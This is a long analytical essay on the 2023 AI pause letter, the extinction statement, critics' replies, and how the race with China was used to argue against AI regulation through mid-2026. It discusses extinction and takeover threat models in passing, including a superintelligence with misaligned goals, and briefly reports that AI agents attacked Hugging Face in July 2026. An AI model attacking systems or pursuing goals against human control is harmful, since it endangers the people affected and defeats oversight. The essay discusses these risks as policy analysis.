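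Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter by the time the press covered it, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. Over 30,000 people eventually signed. The Decoder noted that the early signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and three people from Google's laboratory DeepMind, but nobody from OpenAI. Someone added false names before the institute was ready to publish the letter.

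The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) cites the biologists' moratorium as precedent. The resemblance is weaker than it looks, because the biologists had stopped their own experiments, whereas most of the letter's signatories were not training a model larger than GPT-4, and the companies that might train one had not agreed to pause.

Musk was also an awkward signatory because he had just started an AI company. IndustryWeek's *Elon Musk Forms X.AI Artificial Intelligence Company* (2023) reported a state filing showing that the company was formed on March 9, thirteen days before the date on the letter. Fortune (2023) noted that by April he had reportedly bought thousands of processors for it. A newcomer has an obvious interest in a pause that holds back the leader. Musk had also been one of the institute's early donors, but he didn't write the letter. The institute's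 staff wrote it, with advice from Bengio, Russell and the heads of several other non-profits, and the remaining signatories saw it only when they were asked to sign. Suspicion of Musk is therefore a poor reason to reject the proposal.

The institute gave two answers to people who feared that other countries would catch up during a pause. It said that nobody wins by building a powerful system that nobody can control, and that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. The second answer exposes a weakness in the plan, because six months is also too short for much safety research. The institute admitted that the rules and agencies it wanted would take longer than that, but it hoped the pause would build the political will for them.

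No company paused. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, was not ready to stop. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He also said that OpenAI was not then training a successor to GPT-4 (SiliconANGLE, 2023). A six-month pause would therefore have disrupted his company little at first. His complaint was partly fair, because the letter did not say how to compare the power of different systems. The institute suggested only afterwards that the limit could apply to the amount of computation used in training.

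### The extinction statement

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the danger of AI wiping out humanity as "a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war.

This time the heads of the leading companies signed, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who are among the most cited computer scientists in the world, also signed. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories, made up of executives, researchers and engineers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

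The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* did not call for any specific action. Its stated purpose was to make it easier to voice concern about the worst risks and to show how many experts shared that concern. By that standard it worked, because it made it hard to claim that only cranks worried about extinction. But a company could sign it and start training a larger model the next day, which the March letter would have ruled out. The company heads' signatures are good evidence that they took the danger seriously, or wanted to seem to, but no evidence that they were willing to slow down.

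### What followed

Six months after the pause letter, Gizmodo (2023) wrote that the supposed pause was "more like a firing gun". OpenAI had kept working on newer models, and Meta and Amazon had moved resources into AI. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, Albergotti (2023) also found that companies and consumers had only sped up.

Politicians did respond. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited the letter with making it normal to express deep fears about AI. By September the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from companies, regulators from Europe to China were hurrying to finish their rules, and Britain was preparing a summit on the most capable models. It is hard to know how much of this the letter caused, because millions of people had been trying chatbots since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had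 signed the letter, said in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) that there had been plenty of talk and photo opportunities but no new laws.

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, told Axios that the letter's authors were "virtue signaling" and had hurt their cause with the developers whose help they needed. He was criticizing their tactics, and he may have been right about the letter's effect on developers, since they did ignore it. But Mustafa Suleyman, his company's chief executive, had signed the extinction statement, so at least some developers were willing to endorse the warning itself.

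### Baptists and bootleggers

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, published the fullest reply in June, the 7,000-word *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023) reported that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. Andreessen argued that every important technology since electric lighting had set off a moral panic. He allowed that a panic may contain a legitimate concern, but thought hysteria makes serious problems harder to deal with.

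Andreessen borrowed a distinction from economists who study reform movements. In the 1920s, Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought alcohol was ruining society, and bootleggers profited from it because it closed the legal bars. In his account, the Baptists of AI sincerely fear extinction, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out start-ups and free, open models. He thought the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right, and gave the banking reforms of 2010 as an example. Politicians promised that the reforms would deal with banks that were too big to fail, but the same banks grew much larger.

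This argument is better than an attack on motives because it concerns what the rules would do. It doesn't apply well to the six-month pause, which would have stopped only the largest training runs and let smaller companies carry on. But the institute also wanted developers to obtain a licence before deploying advanced systems. Regulatory capture is a real danger there, because a large company can afford the necessary lawyers and auditors much more easily than a start-up can.

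Andreessen said that questioning motives was not enough, but he often questioned them. He suggested that people who build AI and warn about it are boasting, and quoted the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Oppenheimer that some people "confess guilt to claim credit for the sin". He said that safety researchers are "paid to be doomers" and that the movement had become an apocalypse cult. By his own standard, Andreessen is an interested party too, because he invests in AI companies. His strongest point was that readers should watch what the company heads did, and they did keep building. The institute had already suggested a reason, which was that the companies might like a pause but dared not stop alone. Warning about the race while continuing to race may not be admirable, but it is consistent behavior in a prisoner's dilemma.

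Andreessen argued that AI is mathematics and code and no more wants to kill anyone than a toaster does. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated the essay, noticed that a few pages earlier Andreessen had described the same code as a future "infinitely compassionate" tutor for every child. The warners' claim doesn't depend on whether a machine is alive. Software can pursue an objective without having wishes, as a chess program does when it plays towards checkmate. It can also do so through steps that nobody intended, which matter more as the software becomes more capable. AI agents, which are also code, attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

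He did better when he asked what would prove the warners wrong, and how anyone would know when AI was entering a danger zone. The pause letter gave no good answer. It set its limit at GPT-4 because that was the newest model, and later models did not cause a catastrophe. Developers and outside evaluators now test new models for specific abilities such as hacking, which makes parts of the warning easier to check. But even when a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability, people can still disagree about whether the model would ever use it.

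Jacobs also asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and, if so, where those people were in the Pessimists Archive, the collection of old scares that Andreessen relied on. A collection of only the warnings that proved wrong can't be used to estimate how often warnings are wrong.

### Andreessen's race

In the full version of the same essay, published by his firm, a16z, Andreessen also argued for racing China. He described China's version of AI as a tool of authoritarian control and called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". He therefore argued that the West should develop AI and push it into the economy as fast as possible, which he compared to Ronald Reagan's strategy for winning the Cold War.

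He also argued that nobody could stop AI. Plutonium is scarce, he said, but anyone can learn to build AI from free courses and papers, so a ban would require a world government watching every computer. The spread of free models since 2023 supports much of this argument. It is weaker for the most advanced models, which take huge numbers of specialised chips to train. The institute described the companies its pause would affect as "a very small pool of actors", and Musk needed thousands of processors to join them. A government can track purchases that large without watching every computer.

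The two arguments are also in tension. If AI "is like air", as Andreessen wrote, it is hard to see how China or anyone else could dominate it. A lead in AI is worth racing for only if the best systems are hard to copy, and in that case a small number of companies and governments could agree to limit them. Andreessen could plausibly reply that common models will be everywhere while the best stay scarce, but he would then have to drop the claim that limiting the best models is impossible.

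The comparison with Reagan is also incomplete, because racing was only part of his strategy. He built up American forces, but in 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other.

### The technopanic charge

*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) made a more careful version of the alarmism charge. Nirit Weiss-Blatt studies how the press covers technology, and Adam Thierer and Taylor Barkley work at think tanks that favour light regulation. They granted that AI can pose real threats and that many critics discuss them calmly. They objected to rhetoric meant to terrify the public, which they thought would lead to rules that stopped useful inventions.

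Some commentators blamed the press for much of the public alarm about AI. In June 2022, a Google engineer said that the company's chatbot was sentient. The following February, a New York Times columnist published an unsettling conversation in which Microsoft's chatbot tried to break up his marriage. Editors then competed for the most alarming headline, until Time promoted a cover story with the words "The End of Humanity". If they are right about this sequence, public alarm was already rising before the pause letter appeared.

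The three authors listed signs of a technopanic in a piece of writing:

- quasi-religious language about godlike machines or the end times
- repeated references to films such as *The Terminator*, along with sympathy for violence or uprisings against the technology
- calls for sweeping controls, such as surveillance of research or military action
- silence about the drawbacks of the proposed remedy

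Their leading example was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A week after the date on the pause letter, he argued in Time that a pause was not enough and called for a worldwide shutdown of large training runs, enforced if necessary by destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such runs. Critics had good reason to object, because a threat to bomb another country's computers could start the kind of war that warners say they want to avoid.

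But the list of signs is a poor guide to whether a warning is true. If a technology really could kill everyone, a sensible person would call for sweeping controls, so critics can't use such a call to tell panic from good judgement. Yudkowsky also openly stated the worst drawbacks of his plan, which is why people found the article so shocking. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues included Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, among their examples of extreme rhetoric. He had written that if a superintelligence ever destroyed humanity, it would probably be because it was "competent, with goals misaligned with ours", rather than evil or conscious. Tegmark was correcting the *Terminator* version of the story. He may be wrong, but a critic has to discuss goals and competence to show that.

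Failing to mention a precaution's drawbacks is the most useful sign on the list, because a precaution can harm people even when the danger is imaginary. Walters estimated that the rules on recombinant DNA delayed research by two or three years. The pause letter promised "a long AI summer" of benefits from existing systems but did not mention what patients or scientists might lose if better ones came later. That loss would have been small for a six-month pause but could be very large for an indefinite ban.

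### Whether extinction talk is a distraction

Other critics thought the warners were worried about the wrong things. The computer scientist Michael Littman had made a similar objection to Sherman in 2015, dismissing talk of machines turning on people but worrying that trading algorithms might crash the economy or automated power grids might shut down. In May 2023, the Oxford researchers Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter argued in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* that attention to "long-term imagined risks" does a disservice to people AI is already harming. They pointed to inaccurate systems and to data centres that use vast amounts of water. Nuria Oliver and five other AI researchers made a similar case in The Conversation's *Let’s focus on AI’s tangible risks*.

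In June the journal *Nature* joined them with an editorial that told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. In a passage that the AI Now Institute reprinted, the editorial argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It said the image also lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, the institute's director, said that their letters drew boundaries around "who counts as an expert".

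The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly replied in defense of the warners in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). They thought it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. Their main argument was that some mistakes do much more harm than others. Emergency rooms test many healthy people with mild chest pain, because sending home one patient with a failing heart is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. By the same reasoning, the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. *Nature*'s editors would therefore have needed very strong evidence to dismiss warnings of extinction as "fearmongering", and Price and Connelly doubted that they had any.

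They illustrated the point with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price and Connelly suggested commercial aviation's standard of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

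That standard is easy to defend but probably impossible to apply. Airlines can measure such a small risk because they make tens of millions of flights a year. Nobody could show in advance that a new kind of AI has less than a one in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe, so taken literally the standard would forbid almost any powerful new technology. Price and Connelly's argument that editors shouldn't declare the risk too small to discuss is stronger.

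Their remark about worrying about two things also oversimplifies. A person can hold two worries, but legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited front-page space. Researchers have since run an experiment on readers to test whether one worry crowds out the other. In principle, work on one could also help with the other. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that dealing with AI's present problems could also help to prevent extinction. The Future of Life Institute made a similar point by citing its record, including its support for the European Union's AI Act and for limits on autonomous weapons. An agency that can inspect a model for discrimination already has at least some of the staff and legal powers it would need to inspect one for worse dangers.

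*Nature*'s claim about competition is harder for the warners to answer. When they say AI could end humanity, they are also saying it is powerful, and a general or an investor may remember only the power. In the two-player game, the same speech can raise the value of being the lone racer by describing AI's power and lower it by describing the danger. Russell, who had signed the pause letter, told senators that success in building AI as capable as people would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, tried to separate power from danger when he told Axios that rushing towards disruption is "not necessarily a race you want to win". That won't persuade listeners who doubt the danger, and they are the most likely to race.

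### The Senate hearings

Russell was testifying at one of the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024 under Senator Richard Blumenthal. Rachel Leach studied all six, about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (March 2026). She marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them by theme, and asked which ideas about AI the industry put forward and senators took up.

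She found three: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it to protect American values. On inevitability, William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", since anyone can send software around the world instantly. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Altman spoke as if OpenAI could only either release its technology gradually or build it in secret and release it all at once. Leach points out that he didn't mention the option of not building it.

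Leach thinks that the logic of inevitability led Blumenthal to conclude that a pause was not going to happen. Blumenthal himself gave a slightly different explanation, comparing the industry to a gold rush in which "everybody's trying to get to the gold" and there were hardly any law enforcers. He took the danger seriously, since he thought that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. As a senator, he was also one of the few people who could help write rules for the industry, and that September he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed licences for developers of advanced models. He seems to have thought that Congress could regulate the rush but not stop it.

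The study clearly shows that people at the hearings talked this way, but it is less convincing on who persuaded whom. Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing and Dally only at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from Dally. Blumenthal made his remark at the second, where the three witnesses were Amodei, Bengio and Russell, two of whom had signed the pause letter. Leach also says that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, but her list is more mixed. Nine of the 21 worked for technology companies at the time, and the total reaches 13 only if it includes two professors with ties to the industry and two people who had left it. She doesn't report how often each idea came up, so readers can't tell whether talk of inevitability was frequent or occasional.

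She correctly points out an inconsistency. Witnesses described AI as unstoppable, but also as so delicate that strict rules would stall it. Both can be true only if the rules would stall American companies but not their Chinese rivals, and the witnesses needed to defend that claim.

### Whether the warners were fatalists too

Some scholars think that warners and enthusiasts share the fatalism of "someone will build it anyway". Oldenburg and Papyshev found it in all three manifestos they compared, including one that predicted extinction and another by Andreessen. The language of the 2023 warnings often supports this view. Six months after the pause letter, the historian Yuval Noah Harari asked readers to imagine a fleet of alien spaceships due to reach Earth in a few years. Russell had invented an email in which aliens announce their arrival and humanity sends an out-of-office reply. People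 on Earth can't stop an alien fleet from setting out, so the image suggests that they can only prepare.

The warners' proposals are evidence against the charge that they thought AI was inevitable, since people don't usually ask for a moratorium on something they think will happen regardless. The pause letter said that society had "hit pause on other technologies", and its examples included human cloning and the inheritable editing of human genes. Aguirre argued that China's approval process for chatbots proved that governments can slow AI down when they want to. Yudkowsky's plan was extreme because he thought governments could stop the technology if they were willing to use force. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further than it had in 2023 and called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports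 building it. More than 134,000 people have signed the call.

The charge fits some of the company heads who signed the extinction statement much better. The statement largely assumes that dangerous AI will arrive and calls on the world to manage the risk. Altman told the Senate that his worst fear was that his industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and then talked about how to release the technology, as if OpenAI had not itself chosen to build it.

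## The race with China as an argument about AI laws, 2017 to mid-2026

In July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American executives and officials soon began citing the plan when they asked for military contracts, research money or lighter rules. Andreessen later used the race with China as an argument against regulating AI in general. From 2024 lobbyists and politicians used the same argument against particular bills and orders, but it was much less successful than its popularity would suggest.

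### How the argument reached Washington

Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, said it was an open secret in Washington that you could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. The remark comes from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the argument since 2017. The article draws on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu and two colleagues, one of whom edits Transformer. It compares what executives told the government about China with what their companies wanted at the time. Its evidence is mostly public: congressional testimony, advertisements, budget requests and contracts, along with interviews and other outlets' reporting.

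Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, made the argument to the Senate in April 2018, when senators were questioning him because the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if the United States restricted work such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". He may have been right that Chinese companies would move faster under looser rules, but a country that restricts facial recognition to avoid mass surveillance doesn't lose much when a rival gets better at it.

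Military suppliers had a more direct reason to talk about China. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, argued that if America didn't own AI, China and Russia would. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

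Official bodies also made this argument. In 2021, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In 2024, as Rendall and colleagues note, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War."

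Transformer grants that some of these people sincerely fear China. Its evidence shows that executives often made the argument when it suited their companies, but it doesn't show that the argument won them the contracts. The Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI, and any company selling to a military will mention its adversaries. The article also discloses a conflict of interest, since its publisher's main funder, Coefficient Giving, once supported two of the research groups that the article says helped shape President Biden's China policy. Because the article criticises that policy, the connection if anything makes it more credible.

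### Export controls

The premise that America must beat China can also lead to more regulation. In October 2022 the Biden administration used it to justify one of the most intrusive technology policies in decades, export controls that cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The government tightened the controls in 2023 and 2024. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT appeared, senior officials increasingly worried that AGI was close and that whichever country built it first would dominate permanently.

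The same administration ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. In his farewell address, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes, Biden called for safeguards on AI and insisted that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing it. He evidently saw no conflict between the two aims. Amodei, who asked for slower development in September 2026, had held a similar view in 2024, when he proposed that a group of democracies build AI quickly while denying their rivals the best chips.

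Export controls partly answer the objection that caution at home only helps China, because they also slow China down. If they hold China back by a year, American developers can use some of that year to work on safety and still be ahead. Someone who believes in the race could therefore support strict rules on both chips and models.

It is hard to say how much the controls achieved. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), the controls made AI development in China costlier and less certain, and pushed Chinese developers towards models that need less computing power and chips that comply with the rules. American companies also lost money. When the government began to require licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China, Nvidia took a charge of several billion dollars on unsold stock.

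In December 2025 Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. This makes sense if the race is for customers, but very little sense if the race is to build superintelligence first, since advanced chips are what Chinese developers most lack. Politicians who say that America must win the race seldom specify which race they mean, even though the two call for opposite policies on chip exports.

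### Two bills in California

California's legislature came closer than Congress to writing the 2023 warnings into law. Senate Bill 1047 covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test them and adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, and a new state board would have overseen the work. The state senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May 2024, according to California Compute. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that the technology industry lobbied intensely against the bill and called it an innovation killer.

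Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His message to the state senate didn't mention China (Newsom, 2024). He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, so it would apply strict standards even to a large model doing something trivial. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also rejected the charge of alarmism, disagreeing with anyone who thought there was no problem to solve and writing that the state must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

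He did worry about "curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public, and he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But a governor with that concern has to consider companies moving to Texas as well as competition from China. Lobbyists may have made the race argument to him in private, but on the public record it did not decide the veto.

Newsom also appointed a panel of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to advise on a better approach. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed Senate Bill 53, which drew on the panel's recommendations. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks. Companies face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

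SB 53 singles out models by the amount of computation used to train them, so Newsom's main objection to the earlier bill would apply to it too. He most likely changed his mind because the new law required much less. Developers could comply by publishing what they already did, and Anthropic supported it. OpenAI had written to Newsom that August asking him to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead, and had appealed to the contest with China. That appeal didn't stop the law, perhaps because it is hard to explain how publishing a safety plan would let China catch up.

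### The Paris speech and the Action Plan

On his first foreign trip as vice president, JD Vance told a summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, which had been the theme of an earlier summit. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said (The Washington Times, 2025). He combined the two usual replies to a warning, dismissing concern about safety as nervous "hand-wringing" and treating AI as a race to be "won."

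Vance also warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry, which was largely a complaint about European rules for American companies. He argued that regulation would unfairly favour established firms. He alluded to China when he accused unnamed authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it for surveillance and propaganda, and he promised to protect American chips from theft (The American Bazaar).

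More than 60 countries, including China, then signed a joint statement on AI, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025). The statement was not binding, so signing it would not have slowed American developers, and the race can't have been much of a reason to refuse. Vance later made the race argument more directly. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* quotes him as fearing that if America paused for safety, it could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." This is a better argument than the one about hand-wringing, because it addresses what would happen if only one side paused.

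In July 2025, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, whose cover reads "Winning the Race", made the race official policy and committed the government to "global dominance" in AI. The plan compared the effort to the space race, which had a clear end because everybody could see who had reached the Moon. But the plan aimed for the largest "AI ecosystem", which would let America set the world's standards. America would have to defend that kind of lead forever, so the government would never reach a point where it could slow down without risking it.

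The race was the plan's main stated reason for attacking "red tape". The plan directed officials to look for federal rules that hindered AI, and to consider a state's AI laws before giving it AI-related money. But fear of China probably wasn't what persuaded the administration to deregulate. Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI safety on his first day in office. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the model that caused the most alarm about Chinese progress, that same day, so Washington had not yet had time to react to it.

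The plan was also less hostile to precaution than its introduction suggests. It called for new export controls on parts of chipmaking machines, ways of checking where advanced chips end up, and government experts to test whether the most capable models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and other weapons. It said that because America led in AI, its adversaries would soon have models with the same dangers. It would also have required every federally funded research institution to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, with real enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The White House didn't explain why it considered compulsory screening sensible for DNA but red tape for AI developers.

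### The moratorium on state laws

The most direct test of the race argument came in Congress that summer. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's large tax and spending bill with a clause that barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters called it a moratorium, although it would have stopped regulation rather than research. When Congress overrides state laws, which is known as preemption, it usually replaces them with a national standard, but this clause would have replaced them with nothing.

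Microsoft, Meta and the White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks strongly supported the measure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Its supporters relied heavily on competition with China as an argument. Homeland Security News Wire quotes a lobbyist as saying that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down", and advertisements warned against letting China "get the upper hand".

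Companies did have a fair complaint about complying with dozens of different laws. Doing so costs money even when each law is reasonable, and the burden is greatest for start-ups. But a single national law would deal with that problem as well as no law at all, and the House had voted for no law.

Senator Ted Cruz spent several weeks rewriting the clause to fit the Senate's rules for budget bills (Inside Privacy). His version put states' grants for building internet connections at risk. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a fellow Republican, agreed with him on a weaker version and then backed out, citing "problems with the language". Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the clause. Even Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the whole bill, voted against it.

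Cruz said that China had "hated the moratorium", and blamed its defeat on China, Newsom, the leader of a teachers' union and left-wing groups. PBS noted that he didn't mention the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also opposed the moratorium. Axios (2025) reported that the Senate Republicans who objected thought their states had valuable AI laws and didn't want to lose the internet money. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who had sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, gave robocalls and deepfakes as examples of what states should be free to deal with (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*).

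The race argument clearly failed here, but the margin exaggerates the defeat, because the measure's supporters had nothing to gain by voting for it once the deal with Blackburn had collapsed. The senators also still believed in the race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that at a hearing that May, Cruz said America had to beat China and Cantwell said much the same. When Cantwell celebrated the vote, she still talked about accelerating American leadership. She and her colleagues accepted that there was a race but did not believe that a state law against robocalls would lose it. The argument had this gap from the start, because most state AI laws deal with how people use AI and don't limit how fast anyone can train a better model.

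### Preemption after the vote

Trump tried again without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the ones it found too burdensome. He also threatened the internet grants again. The White House promised to leave alone laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. According to Fortune (2026), Trump reasoned that the industry was driving the economy and that letting states clutter the rules was too risky in a race with China.

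The race argument determined only what the administration attempted, not what happened to the state laws, because a president can't repeal them by order. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which favours preemption, explains that a lawsuit can attack only one law at a time and that the challenger has to prove the law is unconstitutional. In Colorado the Justice Department relied on a case that Musk's company X.AI had brought, and it would have a harder time in cases it brought itself. In March 2026 the White House went back to Congress to ask it to override state laws that impose "undue burdens".

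By then the administration was also preparing a modest safety measure, an executive order on AI and cybersecurity under which companies could voluntarily show the government their new models before release. On May 21, 2026, the White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony. Some guests were already flying to Washington, according to Lawfare. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead.

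Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks had all talked to Trump since the previous evening. But some sources for Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said the White House postponed the signing because several chief executives couldn't attend. Both explanations may be true. The White House released a version of the order after all on June 2, so the race argument led to a twelve-day delay and whatever changes the White House made in the meantime.

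The reviews were voluntary, so a company that feared losing time to China could have declined to take part. That makes the fear an odd reason to stop the measure. Its opponents may have feared that the reviews would become mandatory. That fear is reasonable, but it concerns a future rule and has more to do with distrust of regulators than with China.

Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. States would lose the power to regulate AI development for three years, and in return the most powerful laboratories would have to open their models to scrutiny, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reported that the sponsors argued mainly that the country needed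 uniform rules and that only a law "written by both parties" would last. By mid-2026 nobody had formally introduced the bill.

### Hegseth's comparison

Most politicians who made the race argument avoided saying how dangerous AI might be. But Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote in a memorandum of January 9, 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum set out an AI strategy for what the administration calls the Department of War (2026).

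Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. Hegseth therefore conceded that the military would be using systems that don't fully do so, that this carries risks, and that moving fast means accepting more of them. He did not accuse anybody of alarmism. He made the race argument while admitting the danger, which turns the question into a comparison between two risks.

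That comparison requires estimates of both risks. The memorandum contains neither estimate, and it would make the second risk harder to measure, because testing is how the department would find out how imperfect a model's alignment is. Hegseth listed testing and evaluation among the possible "blockers" to fast deployment. He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a monthly board that could waive any requirement not written into law.

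There is a good case for part of what he wanted. He was writing about adopting models that companies had already built, and an army with outdated software may lose battles and lives. Much of the memorandum concerns ordinary obstacles, such as offices that won't share data. But one of his projects would put AI agents to work on tasks from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. An agent that misreads its orders while doing this work is itself a military danger, so a commander who wants to win also has a reason to wait for the test results.

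Speed can also make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues argue that automation leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis, and that weaker nuclear powers might be tempted to let machines decide whether to launch. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system during the Cold War. Because AI is hard to count, two countries could each believe they would win. Governments might also fear that AI would let an enemy find their submarines and destroy their nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligent attacker. If he is right, coming second in AI would be less dangerous than racers suppose. Oppenheimer's committee made a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb.

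### How far behind China is

Trump gave America's lead as a reason not to slow down. A lead also makes it possible to slow down safely, so its size matters. David Sacks put it at three to six months in late 2025, according to Van Tran (2025). The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Analysts at the Austrian institute oiip describe a "rubber-band dynamic", in which openly available models, many of them Chinese, keep catching up with the frontier within months. At the end of 2026 the best open models were Chinese and still some months behind.

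These figures compare publicly available models. American laboratories have stronger unreleased ones, so the true gap is probably larger. But a country's position depends on more than its best model. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in December 2025 that American chips were generations ahead but that China had twice as much energy as the United States. He also warned against assuming that China can't manufacture. Huang has a stake in the subject because he wants permission to sell chips in China, but China's capacity to build power plants is not in doubt.

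Suppose American developers have a seven-month lead and stop for six months. If Chinese developers keep up their usual pace, the lead shrinks to one month. But some of their progress comes from studying American models and methods, and that part would slow down too. If it accounts for half of their progress, they would advance only three months' worth during the pause, leaving a four-month lead. If American developers worked at half speed instead of stopping, they would lose the lead after 14 months if Chinese developers kept up their usual pace, or after 28 months if half of Chinese progress depended on American work.

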